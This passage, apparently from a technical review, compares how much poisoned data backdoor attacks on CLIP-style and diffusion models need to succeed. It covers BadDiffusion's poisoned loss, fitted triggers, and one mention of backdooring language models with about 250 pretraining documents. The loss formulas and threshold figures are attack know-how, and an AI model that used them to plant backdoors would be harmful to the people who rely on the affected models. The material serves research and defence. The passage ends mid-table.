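With the poisoning rate held at 1%, the clean-label attack went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding as the training set grew. This is strong evidence that the rate alone does not determine success, though the larger sets also produced better networks. The hidden-trigger attack levelled off much earlier. The success rate of one attack without a trigger, which aims to misclassify a single chosen image, fell from 100% to 26% as the set grew. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that attacks tested on datasets of different sizes cannot be compared by poisoning percentage alone. They do not claim that the number of poisoned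 examples determines success in general, and in a second setup, where both backdoor attacks were weak, neither improved consistently with size.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, ran the same kind of test on image-text models, with the trigger in the text instead of the image. They paired pictures of boats with captions about other things and added a rare word or a fixed sentence to each caption as the trigger. The attack aims to make any search containing the trigger return boats, whatever else the text describes. They measured success by Hit@k, the share of triggered searches that return a boat among the top k images. When they enlarged the dataset at a fixed poisoning rate, success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned samples and then levelled off. This happened on both Conceptual Captions and YFCC, a noisier collection of captioned photographs from the web.

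Yao and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned samples while keeping the dataset size at one million pairs. On Conceptual Captions, 50 to 75 poisoned samples raised Hit@5 and Hit@10 above 80%, from 2.6% and 5.8% without an attack. On YFCC, the rare-word trigger needed 75 samples and the sentence trigger needed 250. They attribute the difference to the noise in YFCC, which makes it harder for the model to learn the wrong association. A number that is enough for one dataset may therefore be too low for another of the same size. Hit@10 is also a lenient measure, since one boat among ten results counts as a success.

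One experiment gives the opposite result. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP so that searches for boats would return pictures of dogs, without any trigger. They used all, half or a quarter of COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and kept the poisoning rate at 0.24%. The number of poisoned pairs fell from 1,420 to about 355 as the dataset shrank, but success showed no relation to dataset size. Saturation is not an obvious explanation, because only 52% of the searches on the full set returned a dog among the first ten images. However, this attack changes the meaning of an ordinary word instead of planting a trigger, so clean captions about boats directly contradict the poison, and their number grows with the dataset. The statistical account predicts that the poisoning rate should matter when poisoned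 inputs overlap with clean ones, as they do here.

### The rate in classification

These results change how to read the classifier curves, in which the poisoning rate and the number of poisoned examples rose together. Carlini and Terzis stress that their attack needs a rate orders of magnitude lower than the 1% typical of earlier clean-label attacks, but this difference disappears when attacks are compared by the number of poisoned examples. He and colleagues needed only 50 mislabelled images, 0.1% of CIFAR-10, for an ASR of 97%, while Carlini and Terzis needed 300 for 50%. Image-text models appear fragile in large part because their training sets are far larger, so a similar number of poisoned examples amounts to a much lower rate.

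The number of poisoned examples therefore explains the series with 300 examples better than the poisoning rate does, especially given the fixed-rate results of Schwarzschild and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues, which a rate threshold alone cannot explain. It does not explain the series with 75 examples, where success fell even though the number stayed constant, so clean data can dilute an attack that is close to its threshold. The two series also do not establish how quickly the threshold rises with dataset size. At one million pairs, 75 examples were enough, and at three million the number needed was between 75 and 300. That range includes 225, the number required if the threshold grows in proportion to the dataset.

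Carlini and Terzis's attacks without a trigger, which aim to misclassify one particular image, also suggest some dilution. Three poisoned examples among three million pairs succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million pairs from YFCC succeeded 20% of the time, even though the poisoning rate was the same and there were five times as many poisoned examples. Each figure comes from about 32 models, so chance could explain part of the difference, and the noise in YFCC may also contribute.

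Even when dilution does not prevent a backdoor, it can make the backdoor easier to remove. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their three models with 1,500 poisoned images on 100,000 clean pairs, adding a loss that trains the image and text networks separately on altered copies of their own inputs. This reduced the ASR from about 99% in all three models to 24.7% for the model trained on 500,000 pairs, 10.9% for 1.5 million and 7.7% for three million.

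Clean data from earlier training seems to offer much less protection. Bansal and colleagues also took the public version of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs, and fine-tuned it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The ASR reached 94.6%. Those 1,500 examples are 0.3% of the fine-tuning data but less than 0.0004% of all the data the model was trained on, so the poisoning rate depends on which stages of training are counted. Souly and colleagues later found that about 250 poisoned documents can backdoor language models of different sizes, but in that case the poison was in the pretraining data.

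## Diffusion models whose training procedure the attacker also changes

Carlini and Terzis's attacker could only add captioned pictures to someone else's training set. In the first backdoor attacks on diffusion models, the attacker controls the whole training run, including the loss. The poisoning rate is then a setting the attacker can choose freely, rather than a measure of how much data an outsider managed to alter. Success still rises steeply with the rate and then levels off. With an ordinary trigger on CIFAR-10, the steep rise occurs between about 5% and 10%, whereas a patch backdoors a classifier at around 0.1%. A trigger fitted to the diffusion model moves the steep rise below 1%.

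### The denoising loss

A diffusion model trains on noisy copies of real images. Let x be a training image, ε random noise of the same size and t a step number, typically between 1 and 1,000. The noisy copy is

x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The developer fixes the numbers ᾱ_t in advance. They fall from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so x_t ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network receives x_t and t and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared error

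L_clean = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's estimate. Each time an image comes up in training, the developer draws a new t and new noise. When the finished model generates an image, a program called the sampler subtracts part of the estimated noise at each step and usually adds a little fresh noise.

Under this loss, a network trained on images with a pasted patch would learn only that some images contain patches. It would not learn to turn starting noise that contains the trigger into a target picture, because the noise in training has no pattern. Chou and colleagues therefore changed how noise is added to the poisoned examples.

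### A second loss for poisoned examples

Their attack, BadDiffusion, takes a share of the training images and pastes the trigger onto each of them. If r is such an image and y is the target picture, the noisy copy becomes

x′_t = √ᾱ_t y + (1 − √ᾱ_t) r + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

At the first steps this is almost entirely the target, and at the last it is the triggered image covered in noise. The poisoned examples thus mark out a path from triggered noise back to the target. To follow the path, the network has to estimate part of the triggered image along with the noise:

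L_poison = ‖ε + c_t r − ε_θ(x′_t, t)‖².

The factor c_t grows from near zero at the first step to about one half at the last. When the starting noise contains the trigger, an ordinary sampler subtracts everything the network estimates, so the trigger fades step by step and the target emerges. Training on clean examples still uses the original loss, so noise without the trigger still produces ordinary images.

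TrojDiff, by Chen, Song and Li, works on the same principle, as does VillanDiffusion, in which Chou's team extended its method to more kinds of diffusion model and sampler. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, express all three attacks in one formula. Each noising step keeps some of the picture and adds some of the trigger and some noise, in amounts that differ between the attacks. With no trigger, the formula reduces to ordinary diffusion.

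As with classifiers, the poisoning rate ρ acts as the weight of the backdoor task in what the model minimises:

(1 − ρ) L_clean + ρ L_poison.

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents VillanDiffusion's loss with separate weights for the clean and poisoned parts. If the poisoned part's weight is 4.75 times the clean part's, a poisoning rate of 5% gives the same balance between them as a rate of 20% with equal weights.

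The attacker can poison any share of the training data, since any training image can serve as a poisoned example and all of them share one target picture. Damage to clean images limits the rate, because in Chou and colleagues' scenario the attacker publishes the finished model on a site such as Hugging Face, and a user checks the quality of its images before adopting it. For a version of VillanDiffusion with a text trigger, Lin and colleagues list a poisoning rate of 100%, a rate that would make no sense for an outsider tampering with someone else's data.

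### BadDiffusion's rate curve

Chou and colleagues took a generator that Google had trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs at each of seven poisoning rates. They used five target pictures and two triggers, a grey square and a stop sign, each 14 pixels wide on a 32-by-32-pixel image. The table gives their results for one target, a hat, averaged over three runs.

| Poisoning rate | Poison count | MSE, grey square | MSE, stop sign | FID, grey square | FID, stop sign |
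|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0.158 | 0.080 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 0.0070 | 0.0043 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00049 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 0.000015 | 0.000013 | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 45,000 | 0.0000098 | 0.0000028 | 19.1 | 7.8 |

They conclude that a 5% poisoning rate is enough for an effective backdoor in most settings, but their results support a weaker claim. At 5%, the MSE fell by between 32% and 70%, depending on the trigger and target, and by only a third for the grey square and the hat. At 10%, it was below 0.01 in all ten combinations of trigger and target, and at 20% it was below 0.001.

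An average MSE of 0.158 could mean a blurred hat every time or a perfect hat some of the time. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones, helps to distinguish the two cases. If a share s of the outputs were perfect copies and the rest complete failures, the MSE would fall by that share and the average SSIM would be about s. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the MSE fell by 34% for the grey square, with an SSIM of 0.31, and by 67% for the stop sign, with an SSIM of 0.65. This match suggests that the models produced the hat about a third of the time for the grey square and two thirds of the time for the stop sign. By the same reasoning, both attacks succeeded about 97% of the time at a rate of 10%.

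Larger images needed a higher rate. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a generator of 256-by-256-pixel faces for the attack with glasses and a cat, using 100 epochs on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 photographs. A poisoning rate of 20% gave an MSE of 0.0033. The attack with the grey square and the hat still had an MSE of 0.066 at that rate, which fell to 0.001 at 30%.

### Failed images that score well

The unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model had identical MSE for the hat target with either trigger. Han and colleagues remark that the unpoisoned model produces black images when given triggered noise, which explains the match, because a black image is equally far from the hat whichever trigger was used. The MSE of a completely failed attack therefore depends on how dark the target is. It was 0.106 for the darkest of Chou and colleagues' targets and 0.338 for a picture of a shoe.

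Truong and Le (2026) ran into this problem in *TooBad* when they compared attacks at low poisoning rates. Models poisoned with two earlier methods generated only black images with random artefacts, yet their MSE was abnormally low and their SSIM abnormally high. Truong and Le replaced those scores with an X.

Suppose the target is a white shape on a black background, and the shape fills a tenth of the image. An entirely black output has an MSE of 0.1. An output with a perfect copy of the shape, shifted so far that it doesn't overlap the original position, has an MSE of 0.2. The attacker would surely prefer the second output, even though its MSE is twice as high. An MSE is therefore hard to interpret without the MSE of a failed image for the same target. ASR avoids this problem, but it requires a threshold for how close to the target an image must be to count as a success.

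### How often the model sees the poison

A rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 means 2,500 poisoned images. Training for 50 epochs uses each of them 50 times, for a total of 125,000 exposures, each with newly sampled noise and a new timestep. Carlini and Terzis's 300 poisoned images, used over 30 epochs, give 9,000 exposures.

Chou and colleagues also recorded the MSE every ten epochs for three of the rates, which allows comparison between runs with different rates but about the same number of exposures. The trigger here is the grey square, and the second target, "corner", is the dark one.

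| Poisoning rate | Epochs | Poisoned exposures | MSE, hat | MSE, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 100,000 | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| 20% | 10 | 100,000 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| 20% | 20 | 200,000 | 0.0071 | 0.039 |
| 50% | 10 | 250,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0029 |
| 20% | 30 | 300,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0050 |
| 50% | 20 | 500,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0070 |
| 20% | 50 | 500,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

With 100,000 exposures, a rate of 5% did slightly better than 20%. With 250,000 to 300,000 exposures, rates of 20% and 50% gave similar results. In a run of fixed length, much of the benefit of a higher rate therefore seems to come from the extra exposures, which longer training can also provide. Chou and colleagues also trained models from scratch for 400 epochs at 5%, which gave a million exposures, and the MSE for the hat fell to 0.000003. Those models produced worse clean images, with an FID of 18.0 compared with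 8.5 after fine-tuning.

The pattern is only approximate. At 500,000 exposures, the two results for the corner differ by a factor of almost 40. Chou and colleagues also report two results for the hat at 5% and 50 epochs, with MSEs of 0.158 and 0.074, so results on the steep part of the curve vary greatly between runs.

The number of exposures does not explain differences between laboratories either. Lin and colleagues repeated the attack with the glasses trigger and cat target at a 50% poisoning rate for 50 epochs, or about 750,000 exposures, and got an MSE of 0.26. Chou and colleagues got 0.0033 with about 600,000 exposures. Lin and colleagues suggest that their models needed more epochs, though other training settings may also have mattered.

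All the CIFAR-10 runs used the same 50,000 images, so the share and the number of poisoned examples again changed together. If the attack's success depends on how many times the model trains on poisoned images, adding clean images without changing the number of poisoned images or epochs should weaken it only slightly, but none of these studies tested this.

### How the trigger moves the threshold

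Changing the trigger can have as much effect as doubling the rate. Chou and colleagues varied the size of the grey square, apparently at a rate of 5%, since the results for the standard size match those in their main sweep. Widening the square from 14 to 18 pixels cut the MSE for the hat from 0.160 to 0.013. Shrinking it to 4 pixels raised the MSE to 0.233, almost what a black image would score. Changing the size of the stop sign had no consistent effect.

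Han and colleagues replaced the visible trigger with a faint pattern spread over the whole image, adapted from perturbations designed to fool image classifiers. They then trained the model with VillanDiffusion's loss. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the ASR was 100%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion with a visible trigger. A stronger version of the pattern worked at 2%, although some generated targets were of poor quality.

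Truong and Le also fitted the trigger to the diffusion model. Different triggers already push a clean model's output in different directions. *TooBad* searches for a faint trigger that pushes the output towards the chosen target, so that the poisoned training has to change the model less. The attacker needs access to the model or a similar one. Truong and Le compared *TooBad* with the two earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning for 50 epochs with the hat as the target.

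| Poisoning rate | Poison count | ASR, VillanDiffusion | ASR, UIBDiffusion | ASR, TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 500 | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 3% | 1,500 | 3% | 7% | 93% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, the fitted trigger had an ASR above 85% for the hat, 83% for a cat and 81% for a stop sign. The earlier attacks failed completely at that rate. The three curves have much the same shape, but TooBad's rises steeply at a rate more than ten times lower. A threshold of 5% or 10% therefore depends on the trigger, and diffusion models have no fixed threshold.

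The number of times the model sees poisoned samples during training matters here too. At a poisoning rate of 5%, TooBad reached nearly 100% attack success within three to five epochs. Five epochs at that rate amount to 12,500 exposures to poisoned samples, the same number as 50 epochs at 0.5%.

At a 5% poisoning rate, Truong and Le measured an ASR of 16% and an MSE of 0.187 for UIBDiffusion, while its inventors, Han and colleagues, report 100% and about 0.002. The two groups used the same number of epochs, learning rate and batch size. A stricter definition of success cannot explain the gap, because the MSE does not depend on how success is defined. The fitted trigger's advantage over VillanDiffusion is better supported, since both groups found that VillanDiffusion succeeded only about half the time or less at 5%.

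A different trigger can raise the ASR even after training has ended. Truong and Le (2025) present PureDiffusion, a defence that tries to reconstruct the trigger from a suspicious model. An attacker can use the same method to refine the original trigger, and Truong and Le report that this raised the ASR of existing attacks to nearly 100% with up to 20 times less training. The original trigger had evidently not fully activated the backdoor, so measuring ASR with that trigger at different poisoning rates can understate how far the backdoor has formed.

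The attack's success also depends on the sampler the user chooses. Chou and colleagues found that clipping pixel values to the valid range at every sampling step disabled their backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 20%, clipping raised the MSE for the hat from 0.000012 to 0.109 and left the quality of clean images unchanged. Faster samplers also weakened BadDiffusion, because they do not follow the step-by-step process that its loss assumes. Han and colleagues used VillanDiffusion's loss, which allows for such samplers, and report an ASR of 100% with every sampler they tried.

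The type of diffusion model can shift the threshold even more than the trigger does. Score-based models estimate how to change a noisy image to make it more probable, and these attacks work much less well on them. Han and colleagues' attack on one such model reached an ASR of only 12% at a poisoning rate of 50%, and needed a rate of 98% to reach an ASR of 82%. TooBad reached an ASR of 69% at a rate of 25% and 98% at a rate of 50%. An attacker who trains the model can poison half of the training set, which an outsider could hardly do.

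### Flat curves and the cost in image quality

Lin and colleagues used their benchmark, BackdoorDM, to compare three attacks on CIFAR-10 with a cat as the target. The trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty for TrojDiff and a grey square for the other two attacks.

| Poisoning rate | BadDiffusion, MSE | BadDiffusion, FID | TrojDiff, MSE | TrojDiff, FID | VillanDiffusion, MSE | VillanDiffusion, FID |
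|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 18.2 | 0.07 | 19.7 | 0.03 | 13.5 |
| 30% | 0.000026 | 18.5 | 0.07 | 19.8 | 0.000016 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 0.0000045 | 19.3 | 0.07 | 19.7 | 0.0000029 | 14.4 |
| 70% | 0.0000031 | 21.0 | 0.07 | 19.8 | 0.0000021 | 15.8 |
| 90% | 0.0000025 | 26.5 | 0.07 | 19.3 | 0.0000020 | 21.4 |

For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, a higher poisoning rate brought the output closer to the target but made clean images worse. Most of the improvement in matching the target came before 30%, while most of the loss in clean image quality came after 50%. An attacker who controls training therefore has little reason to go far beyond 30%.

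TrojDiff's results hardly changed with the poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because TrojDiff adds poisoned examples to the dataset instead of replacing clean ones. That could explain the steady FID, since the number of clean images stays the same, but not the steady MSE, since the poisoned share of the enlarged dataset still grows from 9% to 47% over the sweep. The MSE may have levelled off before 10%, the lowest rate tested. If so, something other than the amount of poison must keep it well above that of the other two attacks.

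How much a high poisoning rate harms image quality depends on the trigger. In Chou and colleagues' sweep, the FID for the grey square with the corner target rose from 9.9 at a 5% poisoning rate to 55.4 at 90%. With the stop sign, the FID stayed between about 7 and 9 at every rate from 5% to 90%, whatever the target. Chou and colleagues suggest that a simple trigger makes training more likely to collapse. With Han and colleagues' faint pattern, the FID rose from 19 at 5% to 38 at 90%.

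At low poisoning rates, the models in Chou and colleagues' experiments made better clean images than the pretrained model, whose FID was 14.8 (lower is better). The improvement probably came from the 50 extra epochs of training on mostly clean images, not from the poison. Comparing the poisoned models with one fine-tuned for 50 epochs on clean images alone would help separate the two effects. However, Chou and colleagues report an FID of 28.6 for that model and call it better than the pretrained one, so either the figure or the description must be wrong. Without a reliable baseline, the effect of a small amount of poison on clean image quality remains unknown.

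*Parasite* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) attacks image-to-image generation, in which the user supplies a picture for the model to rework. The attack hides a second picture in the input, too faintly for people to notice, and trains the model to bring it out. Chen and colleagues attacked two large text-guided models, Stable Diffusion v1.5 and Realistic Vision v4.0, using 20,000 clean images. The ASR was already high at a poisoning rate of 5%, and neither it nor the FID changed much until the rate reached 45%. Image quality then collapsed, and the models sometimes failed to generate any image. Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting once poisoned images are about as numerous as clean ones. BadDiffusion did not collapse even at far higher rates, so this does not happen in every attack.

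*Parasite*'s success rate was already high at the low end of the range, so the flat results show little about how much poison the attack needs. A rate of 5% would be about 1,000 images, and a single epoch was enough to install the backdoor. The task may be easier to learn than BadDiffusion's, because *Parasite*'s input already contains the target, whereas BadDiffusion's model has to memorise a picture. Consistent with this, *Parasite* also worked on hidden pictures that were absent from the poisoned data. On Stable Diffusion, the ASR was 97.6% for Chinese characters absent from that data and 98.1% for characters that were in it.

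Attackers have reasons besides image quality to keep the poisoning rate low. According to Truong and Le's 2025 paper, two existing defences that reconstruct triggers work well only when the rate is high and the trigger is simple. In *TooBad*, they also argue for a low rate because attackers can usually poison only a small part of the data, but this does not fit their main scenario, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it.

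### Comparison with the classifier curves

BadDiffusion needed about 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images to reach an ASR probably similar to the one He and colleagues' patch attack on a classifier reached with 50. It needed about 100 times as many even though its attacker also controlled the loss.

The difference may be partly because the diffusion model has to reproduce a whole picture from every level of noise, while the classifier only has to change one label. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the 125,000 exposures average only about 125 for each of the 1,000 steps. But having to produce a picture cannot explain all of the difference, because TooBad's fitted trigger achieved an ASR of 93% with 500 poisoned images and the same kind of target.

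The ASR curves have a similar shape to those for classifiers. In Truong and Le's experiments, VillanDiffusion's ASR rose from 3% at a poisoning rate of 3% to 96% at a rate of 10%, as abruptly as in many classifiers. The MSE can keep improving after the ASR has saturated. With a shoe as the target, Han and colleagues measured an ASR of 100% at every rate from 5% to 90%, while the MSE fell about a thousandfold, from 0.0027 to 0.0000025, although a person looking at the images would probably not notice the difference.

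## Diffusion models poisoned through the training data alone

An attacker who can only add images and captions to the training set must rely on the diffusion model's ordinary training loss to implant a backdoor. Pan and colleagues trained a classifier and a diffusion model on the same poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the trigger fooled the classifier almost every time. The diffusion model's output changed more gradually as the poisoning rate rose, and on one dataset it closely followed the share of poisoned images among those captioned with the target. The success of other data-only attacks also depends on the amount of clean data. In one experiment, adding clean images while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed reduced the success rate from 25% to 1%.

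### The BadNets method applied to a generator

Pan and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, on two small sets of photographs, ImageNette (ten classes) and Caltech15 (15 classes of 200 images each). Each caption was "A photo of a" followed by the class name. To poison ImageNette, they added a trigger to random images from nine classes and changed the captions of those images to "A photo of a garbage truck", the tenth class. They did not add the trigger to any genuine photographs of garbage trucks. The trigger was either a small black-and-white square or a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image.

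For a classifier, this is an ordinary dirty-label attack, and the attacker later pastes the trigger onto an input. But the generator receives only a prompt, so the trigger can appear only in its output.

The researchers generated 1,000 images for the target prompt. One classifier judged whether each image showed a garbage truck, and another judged whether it contained the trigger. With the square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%, the images fell into four groups.

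| Trigger in the image | Matches the prompt | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 54.0% |
| Yes | Yes | 19.4% |
| No | No | 0.5% |
| No | Yes | 26.1% |

Only about a quarter of the images were normal garbage trucks. The model still worked well on other prompts, with an FID of 22.9 both with and without poison.

Almost every mismatched image contained the square, as the poisoned training images did. The square also appeared in 43% of the images that did show a garbage truck, although no training image combined the two. The model had evidently learned to associate the square with the caption and could add it to a new subject.

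Two variations help separate the effects of the caption and the square. When Pan and colleagues changed captions without adding a trigger, the model produced mismatched images without squares. They also tried a clean-label attack, with correct captions. Every output then matched its prompt, but the trigger appeared more often than in the training data. The small distortions that strengthen clean-label attacks on classifiers had little effect on the diffusion model.

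### The share of poison under one prompt

The trigger appeared in 73.4% of the images generated for the target prompt. Pan and colleagues use the term "trigger amplification" when the trigger is more common in generated images than in the training images. Comparing 73.4% with the 10% poisoning rate would greatly exaggerate this effect, because all the poisoned images share one caption, so the trigger appears in more than 10% of the training images with that caption.

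Suppose that a training set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 100 poisoned images join the 1,000 genuine images of the target, so they make up 100 / 1,100, or 9%, of the images with that caption. At 5% the share is 500 / 1,500, or 33%, and at 10% it is 1,000 / 2,000, or 50%. With K equal classes and a poisoning rate of ρ, the share is

ρ / (ρ + 1/K).

The 73.4% should therefore be compared with 50%, which makes the amplification about 1.5 times. A formula in the paper's appendix applies the rate only to images outside the target class, which would lower the three shares slightly, to 8%, 31% and 47%. The table also includes results for Caltech15, where the same rate produces a larger share because each class is a smaller part of the dataset.

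| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share under the target prompt | Outputs with trigger, mismatched | Outputs with trigger, matching | All outputs with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 33% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 50% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 43% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 60% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

On ImageNette, the share of mismatched outputs is close to the share of mismatched training images, as we would expect from a generator that samples from its training distribution instead of choosing the most likely output. Nearly all of the amplification on ImageNette comes from the trigger spreading to images that do show garbage trucks. On Caltech15, the share of mismatched outputs exceeds the training share by about ten percentage points, and the trigger also appears on about 80% of the matching images.

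Part of the amplification comes from guidance, a technique that makes text-to-image models follow their prompts more closely. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε_guided = ε_without + s (ε_with − ε_without),

where s is the guidance weight. A weight above 1 pushes the image towards whatever distinguishes the prompt's training images from the rest. The trigger is such a feature, because it occurs under no other caption. Pan and colleagues used a weight of 5 in their main experiments. Higher weights increased the amplification, especially at a poisoning rate of 10%, but changing the weight had less effect than changing the rate.

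At a poisoning rate of 1%, most outputs with a trigger still matched the prompt, but from about 5%, most did not. Pan and colleagues describe this shift as a "phase transition", but it could occur without a sudden change inside the model. As the rate goes from 1% to 5% to 10%, the poisoned share of the training images with that prompt goes from 9% to 33% to 50%, and mismatched outputs should increase with it. Between 5% and 10%, matching outputs with a trigger became rarer on Caltech15 but slightly more common on ImageNette.

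The choice of which images to poison made a small difference. Poisoning images that had near-copies elsewhere in the training set raised the share of mismatched, triggered outputs on ImageNette from 33.8% to 37.8% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only from 54.0% to 54.5% at 10%.

### Classifiers trained on the original and generated images

Pan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 classifiers and compared their ASR. They trained one on the poisoned data and the other on the same number of images generated by a diffusion model trained on those data. Besides the square and Hello Kitty, they used WaNet's warping as a trigger.

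| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned data, 1% | Poisoned data, 2% | Poisoned data, 5% | Generated images, 1% | Generated images, 2% | Generated images, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87% | 98% | 99% | 0.7% | 14% | 56% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 65% | 86% | 96% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| ImageNette, warping | 96% | 99% | 100% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Caltech15, square | 96% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
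| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 83% | 91% | 96% | 48% | 47% | 65% |
| Caltech15, warping | 90% | 99% | 100% | 30% | 35% | 52% |

At a poisoning rate of 1% on ImageNette, replacing the training data with generated images removed almost all of the backdoor. Most generated images with a trigger matched their prompt, so the second classifier faced something like a clean-label attack, which is much weaker than a dirty-label one. At 5%, more of the triggered images had the wrong subject, and the ASR for the square trigger rose to 56%. It exceeded 70% with two other classifier architectures.

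Pan and colleagues present this as a possible defence and stress that the ASR falls below 2% at a poisoning rate of 1%. It does so for all three triggers on ImageNette but only for the square on Caltech15, where Hello Kitty still had an ASR of 48% and the warping 30%. The larger poisoned share under Caltech15's target prompt can't fully explain these higher rates, because the square almost stopped working under the same conditions. The defence also lowers accuracy, from about 99% to between 91% and 97% on ImageNette and from nearly 100% to between 87% and 91% on Caltech15.

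The classifiers' ASR measures only indirectly how much poison the diffusion model absorbed. On ImageNette at a poisoning rate of 5%, about a third of the outputs for the target prompt had both the square and the wrong subject. If each prompt supplied a tenth of the generated set, these images made up about 3.4% of it. They gave an ASR of only 56%, whereas real poisoned images gave 87% at a rate of 1%. Perhaps the diffusion model does not redraw the square exactly, so a classifier trained on its version responds less to the original. A trigger that slightly warps the image would be even harder to reproduce.

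Generated images can still poison a classifier very effectively. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who trains a diffusion model and publishes it for others to use as a source of training images. The attacker changes the diffusion model's training procedure, so this is not data-only poisoning, but the victim's classifier receives only generated data. The attacker does not have to add a trigger to the starting noise, because ordinary random noise sometimes activates the backdoor.

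In one test, Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each of the 40 classes in CALISA, a set of Canadian and US traffic signs. The planted magenta square appeared in 2.7% of the images requested for the victim class (the class under attack). That is about 27 of the 40,000 images, but the classifier trained on them had an ASR of 100%. With a faster sampler, the square appeared in 3.9% of the victim class's images, but the ASR was only 54%, so the number of poisoned images alone did not determine success. Aiken and colleagues define the poisoning rate as a share of the victim class, which makes it hard to compare with the rates of other attacks. They do not report results for a range of poisoning rates.

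### Diffusion models with the trigger in the input

Classifiers and generators are hard to compare directly because they produce different kinds of output and only the classifier receives the trigger in its input. Another experiment by Pan and colleagues removes both differences by using a diffusion model as a classifier. A program adds noise to an image, and the model estimates that noise under each possible class label. The label that gives the smallest error is the predicted class.

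The table compares such a diffusion classifier with an ordinary ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10 with the square as the trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Poison count | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 99.4% | 62.4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 100% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 98.6% |

The diffusion model needed more poisoned data than the ResNet, but its ASR had nearly saturated at a 5% poisoning rate. On ImageNette at the same rate, only a third of the generated images both mismatched their prompts and contained the trigger. The datasets and models differ, but this suggests that a diffusion model can learn the link between trigger and target well and still generate many normal images, because clean images share the target prompt.

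An additional defence for the diffusion classifier is to ignore its largest error values. On a triggered image, the largest errors for labels other than the target occur around the trigger. Ignoring the largest 10% of error values reduced the ASR to 13.6% at a poisoning rate of 1% and to 45.7% at 10%, but lowered clean accuracy by three to four percentage points.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, also put the trigger in the input. They attack a diffusion model that protects a classifier by adding a little noise to each incoming image and then removing it, which normally removes small malicious changes too. Their attack, DIFF2, trains the diffusion model to preserve one particular pattern, which the attacker has designed to mislead classifiers that have no backdoor of their own.

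In most of the experiments, the attacker controls the training. In a data-only version, a clean diffusion model was fine-tuned with its ordinary loss on CIFAR-10 images, some of which carried the pattern. An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave any wrong label to an image that had passed through the diffusion model.

| Poisoning rate | Poison count | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
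| 0% | 0 | 11.6% | 89.2% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.9% | 88.7% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 79.1% | 88.9% |

The ASR rises steeply at poisoning rates below 1% and levels off soon after. At 2%, it was only about three points below the 81.7% that Li, Pang and colleagues achieved by controlling the training. It makes sense that little poison is needed, because the pattern is already in the input, as in *Parasite*, and the ordinary loss falls when the model restores whatever its training images contain.

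### Poisoning one concept in a text-to-image model

In a dataset with ten classes, a poisoning rate of 5% means that a third of the target class's images are poisoned. A far lower rate can poison the same share of one subject's images if the dataset covers thousands of subjects. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) measured how often individual subjects appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images that developers use to train text-to-image models. More than 92% of the nouns in the captions each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, and even "dog" appeared with only about 0.1%.

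Shan and colleagues' attacks aim to make a model draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog". The word itself is the trigger. A simple version of the attack adds mismatched pairs to the training data, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They tested this version on a model trained from scratch on one million image-caption pairs, which included an average of 2,260 clean images related to each of the 121 concepts they attacked. They used a CLIP model to check whether the generated images still showed the right concept.

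| Poison count | Share of all images | Share of the concept's images | ASR |
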